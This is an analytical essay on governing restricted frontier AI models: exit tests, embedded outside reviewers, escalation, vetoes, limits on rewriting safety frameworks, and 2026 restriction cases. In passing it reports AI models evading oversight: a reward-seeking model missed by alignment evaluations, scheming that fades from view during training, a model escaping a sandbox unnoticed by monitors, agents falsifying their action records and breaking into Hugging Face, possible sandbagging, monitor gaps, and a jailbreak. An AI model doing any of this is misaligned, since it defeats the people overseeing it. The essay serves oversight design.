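Before relying on an exit test, the developer should try it on a model it knows to be faulty. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward-seeking Anthropic model called "Hacker-Opus" that was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in that model, so a clean result from the same evaluations would not be enough to clear a suspect model.

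Reviewers can learn more from versions of a model saved during training than from the final version. Charnock and colleagues explain that scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while pursuing another goal, can increase during training and then stop being visible, so a reviewer who sees only the final version would miss it.

The other option is to test the controls instead of the model's intentions, by instructing a capable model to break out of the sandbox and seeing whether it succeeds. This works even if nobody knows the suspect model's goals, though the attacking model might deliberately underperform. OpenAI found that its Astra model could do this when prompted, without alerting monitors built to catch it. Using a model other than the suspect one as the attacker would reduce this risk.

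Logs from ordinary use are valuable because the model had less reason to suspect it was being tested. After finding a fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to roughly 481 million, including training runs and many evaluations outside cybersecurity. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This result is stronger evidence than 13 clean test runs, although it relied on one Claude model to judge the conduct of others.

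Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. No kind of evidence in this list is enough on its own, so an exit test should require at least two kinds that would not fail for the same reason.

### Inconclusive results

As the Makena case suggests, an inconclusive result should leave the restriction in place. Otherwise the developer would do best with a weak test.

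A developer could get a restriction lifted by repeating even a good test until the model passes. A dangerous model that has a 20% chance of passing on each independent attempt has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five, since 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67. The rules for the exit test should therefore limit the number of attempts and require the developer to publish every result, including those from tests it abandoned.

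After a second inconclusive result, the developer should stop trying to clear the model for general use. It could apply to return the model to particular uses, under controls that would work even if the suspicion were true. If it cannot show that such controls exist for any use, it should retire the model. This will sometimes waste a harmless and expensive model, but the developer can train a replacement without the same history, and may be about to do so anyway by then.

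### Putting reviewers inside the company

Much of this evidence is in internal systems that outsiders cannot see through an API. An embedded assessment gives independent reviewers access like that of employees, usually in the developer's own offices. Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to cover, at a minimum, how the developer monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned.

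| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Systems, staff, documents | All three, on a par with employees who do similar work; the developer gives reasons for any refusal |
| Duration | Fixed, flexible, continuous | Continuous |
| Timing, if not continuous | When the developer likes, on a schedule, after set events, unannounced | On a schedule, with extra reviews after serious incidents or major changes |
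| Independence | Rotation, cooling-off periods before changing jobs, disclosure of conflicts | Reviewers control their reports, disclose conflicts and take no pay that depends on their findings |
| Publication | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions |
| Escalation | None, a senior employee, an oversight body, a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body |

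The table understates how much the timing of a review matters for a suspect model. A developer that decides when to invite reviewers may do so when it expects favorable findings. Tying reviews to set events avoids this, but the reviewers still depend on the developer to tell them that an event has happened. The simplest rule would be to notify reviewers automatically on the day any restriction above a certain step begins.

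A fixed-length visit is easier to staff, but it ends on the planned date even if the reviewers have just found something odd. A flexible visit ends when they have finished an agreed set of tests, which suits an exit test better. Continuous access avoids the gaps between visits and lets reviewers check that a repair still works months later, but it also gives them time to become friendly with the people they are reviewing.

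Some agreements include an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings. Charnock and colleagues note that this could encourage companies to take part. But it would be a serious flaw in a test for lifting a restriction, because a developer could block an unfavourable report and try again with another reviewer.

### Four levels of escalation

Reviewers who find a serious problem need a way to reach people who can act on it. With no formal procedure, they report it to the developer and hope the developer acts. This is the easiest arrangement for a company to accept, but it gives reviewers no recourse if the developer responds poorly.

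Reporting to a designated senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, makes one person accountable for the response and takes the matter away from the team under review. That employee may still play down an unwelcome finding or lack the authority to impose an expensive remedy.

If the company's response is inadequate, the reviewers could go to an oversight body such as the board. How much this helps depends on how independent the body is and how much power it has to make the company act. Reviewers who visit only occasionally may not find out that the company ignored them until their next visit.

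In the most serious cases, such as a probable breach of the law or an imminent threat to safety, the reviewers could send a largely unredacted report to a government body, which may have powers to investigate and order a remedy. But the possibility of such reports could discourage companies from taking part, so Charnock and colleagues leave this level for later and recommend reporting to the employee and the board for now. They would also protect individual reviewers who report serious concerns to the authorities, including from retaliation by their own organisation.

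They do not examine what should trigger an escalation. At every level, the report goes to someone with more authority, but the model's use does not change. A commitment about a suspect model should add a consequence. For example, if the senior employee has not answered a serious finding within 10 days, the finding could go to the board and the model could move one step up the ladder until the board responds.

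### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The monitoring left out some agent traffic and missed all the work agents passed to subagents. Simple attacks also reliably got past the monitors. Anthropic fixed the subagent problem within 24 hours.

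METR described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is the best evidence so far that being inside the company helps. But the review consisted of one person examining one part of one system. METR does not mention assessing what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, such as whether a human reads it in time. METR and Anthropic had not agreed on a formal procedure for escalating a finding that Anthropic declined to fix, and had only tentatively planned a follow-up. METR did not need the company's approval to publish, but it says it removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

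### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, visited OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026 to investigate the agents behind the Hugging Face breach. They had planned to spend two days there, but earlier drafts of their report left questions open, so OpenAI agreed to further visits, for a total of six days.

They analyzed roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. This was too much for a small team to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Those agents were often unreliable and used about $400,000 of API credits.

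The reviewers could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques that could falsify the record of their actions. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms, though the published report explains how significant the redactions are.

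These limits might be acceptable in an inquiry into what happened, but they would rule out an exit test. Reviewers who cannot run the suspect model cannot check whether the developer has reproduced the behaviour or whether the repair works. A developer that quarantines a model should include the reviewers among those who still have access to it.

Outside review also helped less directly. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. In August, while assembling material to share with METR, its staff came across these transcripts, which contained the fourth incident.

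### When Anthropic has to accept a review

Of the three largest developers' policies, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the most detailed rules on outside review. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires an external review of a Risk Report only if the report both covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed its threshold for automated AI research and leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Suspicion about a model's behaviour does not trigger a review.

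The company makes the first judgement itself. In its most recent one, in November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed what appears to be this threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes that decision, citing METR's estimate that AI is accelerating AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic may be right, because its threshold concerns the pace of overall progress and not the productivity of its researchers. But a company should not be the only judge of whether a threshold has been crossed if crossing it means the company must accept a reviewer.

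The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from Anthropic's board, can fill some of this gap. It can request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, whether or not the two conditions hold. It must also approve the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. If the Trust requested a review whenever Anthropic restricted a model on suspicion, those reviews would largely serve as an outside check. But the Trust doesn't have to do this, and a model used only inside the company might not appear in a Risk Report.

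The review normally comes after the decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and any plans to deploy a model, then send the report to the board and the Trust. The reviewers receive it within a week and have 30 days to comment publicly, so their comments can arrive as late as 37 days after the board got the report. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust see the report.

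Reviewers cannot stop a model, but they may publish their disagreements, recommendations and any complaint about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they protect confidential information. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision in most cases. The board and the Trust must also approve if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

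OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise less. OpenAI says in its framework, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, that it will work with third parties to evaluate its models "when available and feasible". Google DeepMind says in its own that its risk assessments include external evaluations "as appropriate". Both promises cover tests of a model, not a review of the company's decision about it, and both let the company decide when a test is worthwhile.

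The chief executives have publicly made broader commitments than those in these documents. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has committed the company to hosting an outside team with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman has made a similar promise of access. As reported, neither commitment includes the power to halt anything.

### The case for a veto

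Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a reviewer without the power to order a stop is only an auditor. They compare this with a bank supervisor, who does not depend on the bank for pay, follows a known series of steps from a question to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. The supervisor's warnings work because the bank believes that an order could follow. They propose giving an outside supervisor of AI developers a short published list of actions it can stop, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level or letting agents operate outside a sandbox. All participating developers would pay into a common fund for the supervisor, and a developer's chief executive could not dismiss the person with the power to order a stop.

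Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that independent evaluators publish reviews and that a government have the legal authority to block dangerous deployments. A government is a more legitimate holder of that power than a private nonprofit, and courts can check it. But until a law grants that authority, the proposal leaves nobody outside the company who can keep a suspect model restricted.

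The practical objection is a shortage of reviewers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapid development and soaring computing costs are straining the people who evaluate frontier models, just as the models' abilities become harder to measure. Reviewers with a veto would need enough time and skill to justify using it. American meat plants cannot slaughter animals for human food without a federal inspector present, so an inspector's absence stops production. Under a similar rule for AI, any gap in a reviewer's staffing would delay the developer, who would then press the reviewer to work faster.

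Capture is a risk because the people who can do this work have often worked for a developer or later will. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts while taking millions of dollars from the company. Rotating reviewers and making them wait before they join a developer would help, but both measures shrink an already small pool of reviewers. Even an independent reviewer may hesitate to act forcefully. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

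Developers also have secrets to protect, and an embedded reviewer could overhear research plans that a rival would pay for. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, limits on what reviewers can take away, and a waiting period before they can work for a competitor. They note that a reviewer under those terms could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join a rival without waiting. Publication is a harder conflict to resolve because a reviewer who blocks a model has to explain why, and the explanation may describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed.

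Outside review creates legal risks for both the developer and the reviewer. A court can order a company to hand over an outside expert's findings, as one did with a consultant's report on a data breach at Capital One. A developer that volunteers for review therefore creates evidence that could be used against it, a risk that a rival can avoid by refusing. To protect reviewers, Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer promise by contract not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. A reviewer with a veto would need broader protection, because a wrongful refusal could cost the developer a lot of money and a wrongful approval could injure people who are not bound by the contract.

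### A veto over lifting a restriction

Most of these objections are weaker if the reviewer can only refuse to lift a restriction that the developer has already imposed. Take the invented firm that loses $1 million a day while its model is limited to approved customers, and would lose $10 million a day under full suspension. Suppose that the model has passed its exit test but still has a 15% chance of being dangerous. The reviewer correctly objects to 60% of dangerous models and wrongly objects to 20% of safe ones, and each objection lasts 30 days. If *L* is the harm that an objection prevents when the model really is dangerous, a power to keep the restriction is worth having when

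0.15 × 0.6 × L > 0.85 × 0.2 × $30m

which holds if *L* is above about $57 million. A power to suspend the model would cost $300 million for each mistake, so *L* would have to exceed about $570 million. A fairly unreliable reviewer can therefore be useful as a second signature on the decision to lift a restriction, even if few people would trust the same reviewer to shut down a product.

The reviewer needs even less expertise to control the timing of a restriction. The reviewer can set the start date, check the developer's file and rule on extensions without judging whether the model is scheming. Anthropic or OpenAI could give its promised embedded team this job immediately.

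A refusal should last for a fixed period and come with written reasons, and the developer should be able to appeal to a second reviewer agreed in advance. The contract must also cover the case where a developer dismisses the reviewer in response to a refusal. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a company facing a costly stop can withdraw from a contract. The best available answer is a term that keeps the restriction in place until a replacement reviewer approves lifting it, so the developer can't end the restriction sooner by changing reviewers.

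## Limiting the developer's power to rewrite its commitment

A promise does little to bind a developer that can change it before the deadline. For example, a company that has promised to suspend a suspect model on day 30 can amend the promise on day 29 without breaking any rule.

Take the invented firm with the 30-day deadline, which can investigate for 45 days at the normal pace or hire the larger team and pay $48 million in total. If the firm can move its deadline from day 30 to day 45, the normal pace costs $45 million plus *A*, where *A* is the cost of the amendment in embarrassment, staff time and lost trust. The firm hires the larger team only when

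45 + A > 48

so *A* must be above $3 million, and a little friction might be enough for that. But suppose the inquiry finds evidence of danger and the firm expects full suspension to last 60 days. Suspension costs $10 million a day and the existing restriction only $1 million, so rewriting the promise would now save $540 million. The firm is most tempted to amend when the investigation is going badly, which is also when the promise matters most.

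### How often developers weaken their promises

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how developers use this power. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and any explanations they had published for their revisions. Seven of the twelve had released more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions and counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what consequence follows.

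Developers made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of these (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. They also added 173 new commitments. If these additions count as changes too, the share falls to about 48%.

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of a revision would learn of each change. Eight of the 12 pairs came with an account. The other four belong to xAI, which explained none of its revisions. With *M* as the number of material changes, *S* as those the account does not point to at all, and *P* as those it identifies only as a general class, the two measures are

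strict rate = (S + P) / M = (118 + 134) / 392 ≈ 64%

lenient rate = S / M = 118 / 392 ≈ 30%

A change falls under *P* if, for example, the developer notes in a changelog that safeguard requirements have become less prescriptive but doesn't specify which ones. The gap between 30% and 64% therefore consists of changes that a determined reader could find by comparing the two versions.

Some of the changes were substantial. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research had included a twofold speed-up as an example, along with the years it was measured from. The company removed both while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling research by outsiders and access by governments. In the next version, it replaced that promise with an optional clause on third-party evaluation, and it did not list this change among the 12 items in its changelog.

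Under the strict measure, developers failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings, and they missed a larger share of weakenings in seven of the eight pairs. Zhu points out that changelog writers may simply be keen on the new material, so the gap doesn't prove concealment. Longer explanations did not help much. The best remedy in the data is a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, which only Anthropic publishes. Zhu checked one redline in full and found that it marked all five material changes, including two that Anthropic's written summaries had not fully identified.

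The study's main weakness is that no person coded the commitments independently of Zhu, who also wrote the coding rules and settled the disputes. Claude models helped with the first pass and did all the reliability checks, even though the sample includes policies from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Two further Claude models recoded 50 items. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and on the direction of those changes. The agreement score for whether a developer had announced a change was only about 0.6, below the 0.667 that content analysts want for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced, so the lenient rate is more reliable than the strict one. On the 50 items, the strict rate was 52% and 55% in the two models' coding and 58% in Zhu's.

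The results also depend on whether one counts commitments or whole sections. By section, the strict rate is 49% and the lenient rate is 20%. Zhu classed changes that went in both directions as weakenings, and without them the weakening share is 70%. Finally, a weaker commitment is not always a worse one, and dropping a useless test adds as much to the count as dropping a promise to pause.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

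Anthropic's move from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made the most material changes of any revision in the study. The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central promise | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Recommendations for the whole industry, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
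| A deployed model with inadequate safeguards | Interim measures first; if those fail, "we will de-deploy the model" | No withdrawal clause; a Risk Report explains why the benefits justify the risks |
| Training a model that needs stronger security | "we will pause training until we have implemented" it | A promise to delay only in two situations defined by what rivals do |
| Amending the policy | The board approves, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust; Anthropic publishes the new text before it takes effect | Same approval; Anthropic publishes the new text before or on the day it takes effect |

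Under the old wording, Anthropic promised to act "promptly" while stronger safeguards were missing, but set no limit on how long interim measures could last. It expected to need stronger restrictions only rarely. A footnote also let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace this escape clause to 2023, when it covered only an "extreme emergency"; Anthropic broadened it in 2024. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the old commitments were conditional in principle.

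Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It added the Risk Reports, the roadmap of safety goals, and a new risk category for models in a position to sabotage important work. It dropped the higher tiers of safeguards planned for future models and a promise to make a full safety case for any model able to replace a junior researcher.

By Zhu's count, the revision weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. In its announcement, Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments, but it did not fully identify 58 of the 86 changes, and it did not mention 27 of those at all. One of the 27 was the removal of a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The list's only entry was cyber operations, for which Anthropic had said it would consider limiting access or releasing models in phases. The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed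 later that year happened during cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic had promised to record the differences between versions in a changelog. In the entry for version 3.0, it calls the update a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. It has published redlines for five other revisions, but not for this one.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), pointing out that Anthropic "has always had the ability to revise the RSP". He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself to pause, and he holds Anthropic responsible for that impression. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the change abandons many earlier commitments. Other critics said that Anthropic employees had described the policy to them as binding, and that a company free to change a commitment at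 any time has not really made one.

Karnofsky is right about the text of the old policy, which included an amendment rule that anyone could read. But the critics are right that, because of this rule, the policy was a statement of what Anthropic intended to do, and the public had no way to hold the company to it.

Changing the policy took effort. Karnofsky began pushing for the new version in February 2025, a year before it appeared, and rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy "anytime". But the effort seems to have gone into persuading people inside the company, and smaller changes have since come quickly. Anthropic amended the policy four times in the 134 days after version 3.0 took effect. A 90-day restriction that began in mid-April 2026 would have run under four versions of the policy. Most of these amendments were minor, and some were improvements. For instance, the company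 now says it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations its commitments don't cover, which is a welcome statement of intent but doesn't oblige it to do anything.

### Why some flexibility is worth keeping

Karnofsky argues for looser promises largely because of problems with the strict ones. Anthropic's early thresholds were partly guesses, and the company has since redefined several of them. The old policy also led Anthropic to focus on the work mentioned in it. The company concentrated on a few measures against the theft of model weights, such as limits on how much data can leave its network, and Karnofsky worries that more ordinary security work suffered.

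Strict consequences can distort judgement too. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop development, possibly for years. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he expected the pressure to grow.

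Some questions also stay open even when a company works hard to answer them. Anthropic tightened its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky reported that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

The same experience offers some support for firm promises. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) without a policy much like the old one. Many teams had to cooperate, and they did so because the goal was public and the company's leaders backed it. He concludes that a promise works best when its target is ambitious but achievable.

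Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favorably. They would rather have a company admit its limits than leave in place a commitment it won't follow. But they think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as requiring the board's approval before it deploys models above a certain level of capability.

Most of these arguments are about promises made years ahead, for models that did not yet exist. They are much weaker against a 90-day rule for a model that the developer has already built, tested and restricted, because the developer roughly understands the model by then and a badly chosen rule will do damage for only a few months. The worry about distorted judgement still applies, since staff may hesitate to call a model suspect if they know that nobody can soften the restriction afterwards. This is another reason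 to tie the first step to a recorded fact, such as a sandbox failure, rather than to a formal finding by management.

Karnofsky wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making all policy changes hard. An amendment rule can partly achieve this by controlling when a change applies.

### Five ways to bind a developer

| Method | What it adds | How a developer could get round it |
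|---|---|---|
| Approval by a board or trust | Someone other than the managers running the model must agree | Choose sympathetic directors, or give the outside body only a right to be consulted |
| Notice before any weakening | Staff, journalists and regulators have time to object | Announce the change early, or call it a clarification |
| A freeze, so that no weakening applies to a restriction already running | The developer gains nothing by amending in the middle of an inquiry | Repeal the freeze first, or reinterpret the old text |
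| A contract with an outsider | A second party must consent and can sue | Pay damages, or pick a partner who wants the model back |
| Statute | Only legislators can change the rule | Lobby, or keep the promises that the law enforces vague |

Anthropic already uses the first method. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. This rule did not change in February 2026, and it did not preserve the promise to pause. Requiring the trust's consent would be a stronger check than consulting it. Anthropic gave the trust that kind of power over the choice of outside reviewers in April 2026, so extending it to any weakening of the policy would not be a big step.

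A notice period must be longer than the restriction to stop a developer from postponing its deadline. If a developer must give 20 days' notice and has a deadline on day 30, it can announce a later deadline on day 1, and the new rule will take effect on day 21, before the original deadline. The notice period might therefore need to exceed 90 days, which would also delay sensible corrections for every other model.

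A freeze avoids this problem. The developer can correct its policy whenever it likes, but a looser rule applies only to restrictions that begin afterwards. When managers loosen a rule, they don't yet know which model it will help, so they are more likely to judge the rule on its merits. If the old rule proves harmful in the current case, the outside reviewer can agree to waive it.

The freeze is part of the same document as the restriction, so the developer could repeal the freeze one day and loosen the restriction the next. To prevent this, someone outside the company's management must have a veto over changes to the freeze. A contract could give an outside reviewer that veto. An insurer, or a nonprofit that does not depend on the developer for income, would be a better partner for this contract than customers, many of whom want the model back.

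A developer can also escape a rule by reinterpreting it, without changing the text. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", and version 2.2 of the policy left that officer or the chief executive to resolve unintended ambiguities. Someone has to interpret the policy, but the same people could avoid a restriction triggered by "a second incident" if they can decide that the latest incident doesn't count.

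An amendment clause for a partial restriction could cover these cases in five terms:

- The version in force when a restriction begins governs it until it ends, except that stricter rules apply at once.
- A change that both tightens and loosens counts as loosening, which is how Zhu coded such changes.
- The outside reviewer settles disputes about what the text means and must consent to any change in this clause.
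- The developer publishes a redline of every revision, with a list of the commitments affected and whether each became stronger or weaker.
- The reviewer keeps a dated copy of every version.

Zhu's findings support including the last term. In nine cases, a developer had replaced a file with changed text under the same version label or at the same web address, without marking it as new. Two of those changes were material.

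### What the law requires now

Statute is the only method in the table that does not depend on the developer's consent. The US Environmental Protection Agency could not move its hazardous waste deadlines in the 1980s because Congress had written them. Under the new AI laws, however, each developer writes most of the promises that the law then enforces.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, and comply with" a published safety framework, in the words of a California Legislature analysis. A developer can therefore break the law by ignoring its framework, but it can also change the framework. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes that developers must update their frameworks every year. If a developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law does not require advance notice, so a developer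 could loosen a restriction before publishing the change or the reasons for it. A California State Assembly analysis describes the bill as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely tracks the California law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and it also requires large developers to follow their frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The invented firm would lose $1 million in about two and a half hours of full suspension. Even if California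 counted every day of delay as a separate violation, the firm would pay at most $1 million a day to avoid losing an extra $9 million.

New York's RAISE Act gives a new state office the authority to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That office might be able to require more detail about how developers handle suspect models without waiting for another law.

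Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor might notice that a developer had ignored its own deadline. But Zhu warns that an auditor who works only from the current text will treat every unannounced change as part of the baseline, so auditors would also need the earlier versions.

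The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to carry out the measures in their frameworks and to reassess those frameworks at least once a year. They must send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The changelog requirement is more demanding than California's justification, but a changelog that describes changes only in general terms would probably satisfy it.

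So far there is no sign that the duty to justify changes has made developers' accounts more complete. Zhu's strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after, but eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect. Zhu recommends requiring developers to list every material change and its direction.

Even a strict duty to comply covers only the document that a developer designates as its legal framework. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and meets its legal obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. A promise about suspect models that appears only in the voluntary policy may therefore have no legal force. The compliance framework has an itemised changelog, but Anthropic has removed the three earlier versions from its website, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against them.

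Published accounts of these laws and the Code describe deadlines for reporting incidents, summarising risks and updating frameworks, but none for deciding what to do about a model under a partial restriction. In California, a developer could set such a deadline by writing an expiry date into its legal framework. Missing the date would then be a violation, but the developer could still amend the framework the day before. To close that gap, legislators would need to require that the version in force when a restriction begins governs it until it ends.

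## How restrictions on AI models began and ended in 2026

The US government, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted advanced AI models in 2026, and almost none of the restrictions came with a deadline for deciding whether to keep them. Export controls cut customers off from two Anthropic models for 19 days. OpenAI held back its Astra model for about four weeks. Anthropic has limited access to its Mythos models since April, and on 30 November it announced several more measures, three of which are listed separately in the table.

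| Restriction | What set it off | Date and default | Exit test | Outside reviewer | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | A reported jailbreak | No public date; the controls continued until officials acted | "Fix" the jailbreak | Commerce Department judged Anthropic; no other agency reviewed Commerce | Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June; access returned on 1 July |
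| OpenAI's limits on Astra, 7 August | Tests that could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability | No date; paused work stayed paused | Safeguards good enough in OpenAI's judgement | Outside testers, with no stated veto | Release on 3 September |
| Limited access to Mythos models, April | Apparently the danger of misuse | No known date; each new version inherits the limit | None known | None known | Still in force |
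| Delay to pretraining, November | No incident; Anthropic raised its own standard | January at the earliest; Anthropic can extend it | Anthropic is "satisfied" with its progress | Embedded evaluators, with no stated veto | Still in force |
| Pause in general release of new frontier models, announced 30 November | Misuse filters below Anthropic's standard | No date | Filters reach that standard | Same as above | Still in force |
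| Wait before a new model helps with capabilities research, announced 30 November | Any new model that advances the frontier | 14 days, then it lapses | None | Same as above | Ends automatically for each model |

### Nineteen days of export controls

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring its Mythos or Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic shut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

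The government has not published the order, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* relies on Anthropic's statement that it cited "national security authorities". A jailbreak of Fable reportedly triggered the order. That would count as a failed safeguard, but outsiders could not check whether this was the trigger because they had neither the order nor the government's evidence.

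Senior technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Holds Talks With US in Bid to Lift Curbs* (2026). In the last full week of June, the government let the company release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" US organisations, according to Aaj TV's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. By the next day, Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

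It is much less clear what persuaded the government to lift the restrictions. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says nobody had explained which changes or assurances led to the decision. The talks, the staged return and the extra safeguards are on record, but no public evidence shows that the new safeguards stopped the original jailbreak.

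About a week into the ban, the administration's position was that Fable could return once Anthropic had "fixed" the jailbreak. Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, called this impossible. A model that is good at writing secure code also knows how code fails, so a user can get past a filter on attacks by asking for help with defence. Anthropic could close that gap only by removing the filter, which would leave nothing to bypass, or by removing much of Fable's ability to code. The controls ended less than two weeks later. If Mowshowitz was right, officials settled for less than a fix. That may have been a sensible compromise, but outsiders can't tell what standard officials used instead, because the only known condition for lifting the ban was one Anthropic could not meet.

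Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Amodei now wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. That doubt seems right, though an order with written reasons and an automatic end date would at least let a court or another agency examine the judgement.

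Anthropic had a strong reason to settle quickly even without a deadline, because its customers had lost both models on the first day. The order may also have slowed repairs to the models, since Anthropic needed a licence before its foreign staff could use them.

### What OpenAI stopped in August

OpenAI's August halt was two overlapping halts with different causes. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well) on the latest models intended for release. Some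 of the paused training was for Astra, which OpenAI says had no part in the breach.

The other halt began with a test result. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, which is its frontier safety framework. It announced this the next day in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

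- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish.

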